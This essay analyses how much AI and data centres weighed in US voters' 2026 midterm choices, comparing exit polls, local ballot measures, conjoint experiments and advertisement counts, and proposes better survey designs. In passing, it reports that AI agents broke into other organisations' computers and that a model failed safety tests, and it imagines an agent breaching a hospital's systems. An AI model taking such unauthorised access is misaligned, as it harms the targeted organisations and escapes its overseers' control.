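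Pollsters also ask people to rate how important a goal is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. Because respondents can call every goal very important without giving anything up, these ratings show which goals people approve of but provide little evidence of how salient those goals are or which would decide a vote.

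### How much AI counted in the vote

Exit pollsters question a sample of voters as they leave polling stations. They add interviews with people who voted early or by post, then adjust the sample to match the official results. Unlike most opinion polls, exit polls cover only people who voted.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) compares the main election surveys. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres either crucial (23 percent) or a major factor (33 percent). In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four voters called AI data centres crucial. The two surveys roughly agree on the share of voters who answered "crucial", and NBC's 56 percent is higher mainly because it includes the "major" answers.

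NBC's respondents could call as many issues a factor as they liked. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90 percent, the cost of living for 89, the war in Iran for 74, immigration enforcement for 73, and AI and data centres for 56. These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. A candidate who saw only the 56 percent could easily miss that AI came well behind the others.

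People also tend to say an issue influenced them if a pollster asks about it. TrueDot.ai tested this in an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters on 29 October. It asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them.

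With close to 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, and this one was 24 points. OpenAI's interest in how much voters care about data centres can't explain the gap, since both halves answered the same sponsor's survey in the same week. The direct version gave almost the same result as NBC's exit poll, so NBC's figure might also have been much lower if interviewers had first let voters say that AI made no difference.

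When the TrueDot survey asked people to choose the single most important issue, 3 percent named data centres, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. An NBC poll in October also found 3 percent for AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article argues that 3 percent is still remarkable for an issue that hardly existed in 2024, and that some voters who chose the cost of living were thinking of data centres and their electricity bills.

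The 1 percent figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His quoted remarks don't give the sample size or exact question wording, so the figure deserves less weight than the others. But it fits the results of *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters. Their top motive was the cost of living, and health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also played a part. AI was not among the leading motives.

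Cygnal's respondents did show some concern about AI, however. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The list of issues a survey offers can change its result. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) reports that 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress in May. Earlier surveys in the series hadn't offered AI as an answer.

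The alternative to a list is an open question, such as the one Gallup has used since the 1930s, which asks people to name the country's most important problem. In a 1987 study by Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, fewer than 3 percent of people named the energy shortage, public schools, abortion or pollution when asked an open question. When interviewers read out those four and said that people could also name something else, 60 percent picked one of the four. An open question would therefore be a tougher test of public attention to AI than any of the 2026 lists.

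The political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005 that open questions about problems can miss an issue that matters a great deal to someone who doesn't think it is currently going badly. A voter who cares about AI safety but trusts the companies to handle it would probably name something else.

### The votes on data centres

Local ballot measures record how people voted. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports the count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. On 3 November, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

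Only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected their measure, a proposed review requirement for large developments. The measures that passed ranged from outright bans to a rule in Perry, Ohio, requiring the biggest data centres to offer financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes earlier in the year.

Lundry counted 46 wins out of 47 for the side that wanted restrictions. Much of the difference between his count and Ballotpedia's seems to come from Maine, where he lists seven moratoriums or pauses and Ballotpedia lists three. Reason mentions two defeats for opponents of data centres, while Ballotpedia and Lundry report one. These differences don't change the overall picture, because most of the results were lopsided. The side that wanted restrictions won 73 percent of about 260,000 votes.

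In February the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre. Residents collected enough signatures to force four votes on the decision, and the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer. Voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80 percent.

The wording on the ballot made a difference here too. The side favouring restrictions averaged 76 percent when the ballot mentioned data centres and 64 percent when it did not. Votes on procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on any very large development, were much closer. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

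These results are excellent evidence of local opinion but weaker evidence of national opinion. Residents often force a vote because they already dislike a project, so the places that voted were not a random sample. And 260,000 is only about a quarter of one percent of the more than 100 million Americans who voted in the 2022 midterms. Polls suggest much wider opposition, though. CNBC found that 63 percent of voters didn't want an AI data centre nearby and 13 percent would support one. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

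A ballot measure can't show how much an issue matters to voters when they choose candidates, because they vote on the measure separately. Someone can vote to block a data centre and then ignore the issue when choosing between candidates for Congress. Exit polls suggest that many Republicans did this. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

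### How one voter can fit all the figures

An imaginary voter in Ohio thinks AI is developing too fast and votes to ban data centres from her town. Outside the polling station she tells an interviewer that AI and data centres were a major factor in her vote for Congress. A week later another pollster asks what drove that vote, and she says the cost of living. Both answers can be true because more than one issue can influence a vote, so the surveys' results can be consistent. The table paraphrases the questions.

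| Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI developing? | 2,140 adults | 64% said too fast | AP-NORC |
| Should this town restrict data centres? | About 260,000 local voters | 73% voted to restrict them | Lundry |
| Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote? | Voters in NBC's exit poll | 56% said crucial or major | Lundry |
| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote at all, and how much? | Half of TrueDot's 1,952 registered voters | 33% said a lot or some | Lundry |
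| What was the most important issue in your vote? | All 1,952 | 3% said data centres | Lundry |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal's respondents | 1% said AI | Mills |

The figures fall as the questions set a higher bar for an issue. A person can say that AI is moving too fast without comparing it with other issues, but to name AI as the main reason for their vote, they have to rank it above inflation, health care and a war. The questions also differed in subject, with some about AI, some about data centres and some about both, so the table can't show exactly how much of each drop comes from the wording.

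An issue can hurt a candidate even if few voters name it as their top issue. If 3 percent of voters chose a candidate based on data centres alone, and all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by six points. That is an upper limit, because many of those voters would have backed the same candidate anyway. An issue can also sway voters who rank it third or fourth if the candidates seem similar on the issues ranked above it.

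### Which AI issues voters have in mind

Most of the election evidence is about data centres, which are only loosely connected to frontier risk. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, 15 percent said harm from AI, 15 percent said strain on the power grid, and 13 percent said water use. A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bills.

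Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. That seems right for most of the local votes, though money wasn't the only grievance. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves.

People think of other dangers when asked about AI in general. In interviews that accompanied the AP-NORC poll, a truck driver in Minnesota worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries, and mentioned the film *The Terminator* when he talked about losing control of AI. A teacher in Utah worried about AI's effects on children. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said in a Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one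 thing AI had done.

About 8 in 10 adults want the government to prevent loss of control of AI, but none of the 2026 vote questions separated that concern from jobs, children or electricity. A candidate who cites the 56 percent from NBC's exit poll as support for testing frontier models therefore overstates what the poll measured, because a voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer.

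Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on the issue. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

The Democrats may have a real lead on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the poll, and Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, publicised it. The poll covered people who had just voted in an election that the Democrats won heavily, while AP-NORC surveyed adults nationwide six weeks earlier and asked about AI as a whole. The Democrats' standing on frontier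 safety could be very different from their 21-point lead on data centres.

### Did the shocks of autumn 2026 raise salience?

Voters heard a lot of alarming AI news before the election. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its safety tests. To find out whether this made AI matter more to people's votes, a pollster would have to ask similar samples of voters the same question before and after the news.

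The AP-NORC poll is a single reading from late September, so it can't show a change. Comparing Navigator's 1 percent in May with Cygnal's 1 percent in November suggests that AI didn't become a leading issue, but Navigator asked about priorities for Congress in battleground districts, while Cygnal asked what drove people's votes. Even if the share of people putting AI first had grown by half, from 1 to 1.5 percent, two surveys of 1,500 people would usually fail to detect the change with confidence.

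The anger over data centres began before the September news. Cygnal's *Poll* (2026), published on 12 August, already listed data centres among the forces shaping the electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration. The autumn's events may have made some people worry more about losing control of AI without changing how they voted, but none of these surveys could detect this kind of worry.

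A better method for the next election would be a rolling survey, in which researchers interview a fresh random sample every day for several months. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during that time, they could compare answers from before and after. The survey should list loss of control, jobs and data centres as separate issues, and respondents should name their three most important issues as well as the top one.

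### Experiments on regulation and on warnings

A conjoint experiment avoids some of the problems with direct questions. Researchers show people two invented proposals and ask which one they prefer. They vary the proposals' features at random, so they can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. People also have to weigh features against each other, which an ordinary rating doesn't require.

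Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person made nine choices between proposed AI regulations, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

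Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were about a quarter as large. The figures for safety and innovation include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. These made up about 43 percent of pairs and pull both figures towards 50. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time.

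| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or company rules? | International or national rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No statistically significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
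| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Respondents in the United States were among those with the strongest preference for safety, and across the seven countries, being on the left or right made no clear difference to the kind of regulation people preferred. But Americans didn't favour international rules over national ones, so a candidate can't assume that voters who support safety would also support a treaty.

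Respondents in the study also rated how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Support was high in every country, but agree-or-disagree questions usually exaggerate support because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The choices between proposals avoid this problem, but none of the proposals mentioned a drawback. A voter who preferred safety in those choices may feel differently about a rule that delays a useful medical product by six months.

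The experiment also did not cover frontier risk directly. People may want different rules for a model that helps people make viruses than for police cameras or autonomous weapons. The experiment took place before the break-ins of 2026, and the regulations it tested were not part of any candidate's platform.

People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. The study measured these views but didn't change them, so it doesn't show that a campaign can create support for regulation by warning people. Cautious people may be more likely both to fear AI and to like safety rules.

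In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see news headlines about AI that stressed catastrophic risk, present-day harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk, but didn't make them less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. People stayed more worried about present-day harms than about catastrophic risk throughout.

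This finding is useful to a candidate who fears that talking about loss of control will make voters forget about jobs or children. But the experiment measured concern shortly after people read a headline. In a real campaign, voters also hear opponents answer the warning, and they may have forgotten it by election day. The experiment also didn't ask people to rank AI against issues such as inflation, so the increase in concern doesn't show that AI became more salient to them.

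### What advertisement counts can show

Campaigns pay to test messages before they broadcast them, so their advertisements give some evidence of what they think voters care about. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races between July and October (100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor). It counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that used these messages, so both sides must have used them in 17 races. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption.

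Tech Oversight searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". The terms it lists don't include "AI", despite the report's title. The total could therefore include an advertisement about police cameras and miss one that warned about AI escaping human control without using a listed term, so it is a poor measure of attention to frontier risk.

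The organisation wants tougher rules for technology companies and urges Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to find many of these advertisements. It published its method and acknowledges that it missed streaming services and some stations. But in searching online advertising, it prioritised candidates and groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats. That could exaggerate the four-to-one gap between the parties. The count also gives the same weight to a race with one small advertisement as to a race with hundreds.

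It is harder still to tell whether the advertisements worked, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats of all kinds. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

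Reason mentions a contrary analysis from a social media post, which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This proves just as little, because candidates in close races usually win by less than candidates in safe ones, and Tech Oversight says the messages appeared in 86 percent of Senate races that forecasters rated as toss-ups and in all such races for governor. Candidates who used the message would therefore have had worse results on average even if it gained them votes.

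### Does a detailed plan win votes?

None of these polls, votes or experiments tested whether a detailed plan for frontier AI helps a candidate. The regulation study varied policies without attaching them to candidates, and the exit polls didn't measure what voters knew about any candidate's platform. The experiments on candidates who take vague positions suggest that detail may help a candidate little, but they were mostly about better-known issues such as public spending and health care.

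A conjoint experiment with candidates would be a good start. Each respondent would see pairs of invented candidates whose party, experience and positions on prices, health care and immigration varied at random. Their AI plans would also vary at random among four forms: no mention of AI, a promise to "make AI safe", the detailed Senate pledge on independent testing, or an equally detailed pledge to vote against new duties on developers. Including both detailed pledges would separate the effect of being specific from the effect of favouring regulation.

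With 2,000 people making six choices each, every version of the AI plan would appear about 6,000 times, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points between two versions. The researchers could measure salience without asking people how much they care by comparing the plan's effect with that of a candidate's position on prices. They should also tell some respondents what the plan would cost and show others an opponent's attack on it.

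Such experiments can predict real behaviour well. Jens Hainmueller and two colleagues compared several survey designs with Swiss referendums on individual citizenship applications, and the design that showed people pairs of applicants came closest to the real votes. But a survey makes every respondent read the AI plan, while most people in an election may never hear of it, so the experiment would measure how persuasive the plan is to voters who know about it.

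A field trial could measure the effect on real votes. A campaign would take 200 similar precincts, the small areas in which American officials count votes, and choose half at random to receive leaflets with the detailed plan. The other half would get leaflets of the same length that promised only to make AI safe. If the candidate's share still varied between precincts by about four percentage points for other reasons after researchers allowed for past results, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 1.6 points.

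One trial would provide little evidence about other candidates, so researchers would need to repeat it with Democrats and Republicans, and with plans for and against new rules. They should publish the design before the election and commit to releasing the results, since a campaign might otherwise not disclose that its plan lost votes. If the detailed plan did well in the survey experiment but made no difference in the precincts, the most likely explanation would be that few people had read the leaflet. Researchers could check this with a short survey in both sets of precincts, asking voters what the candidate had promised to do about AI.
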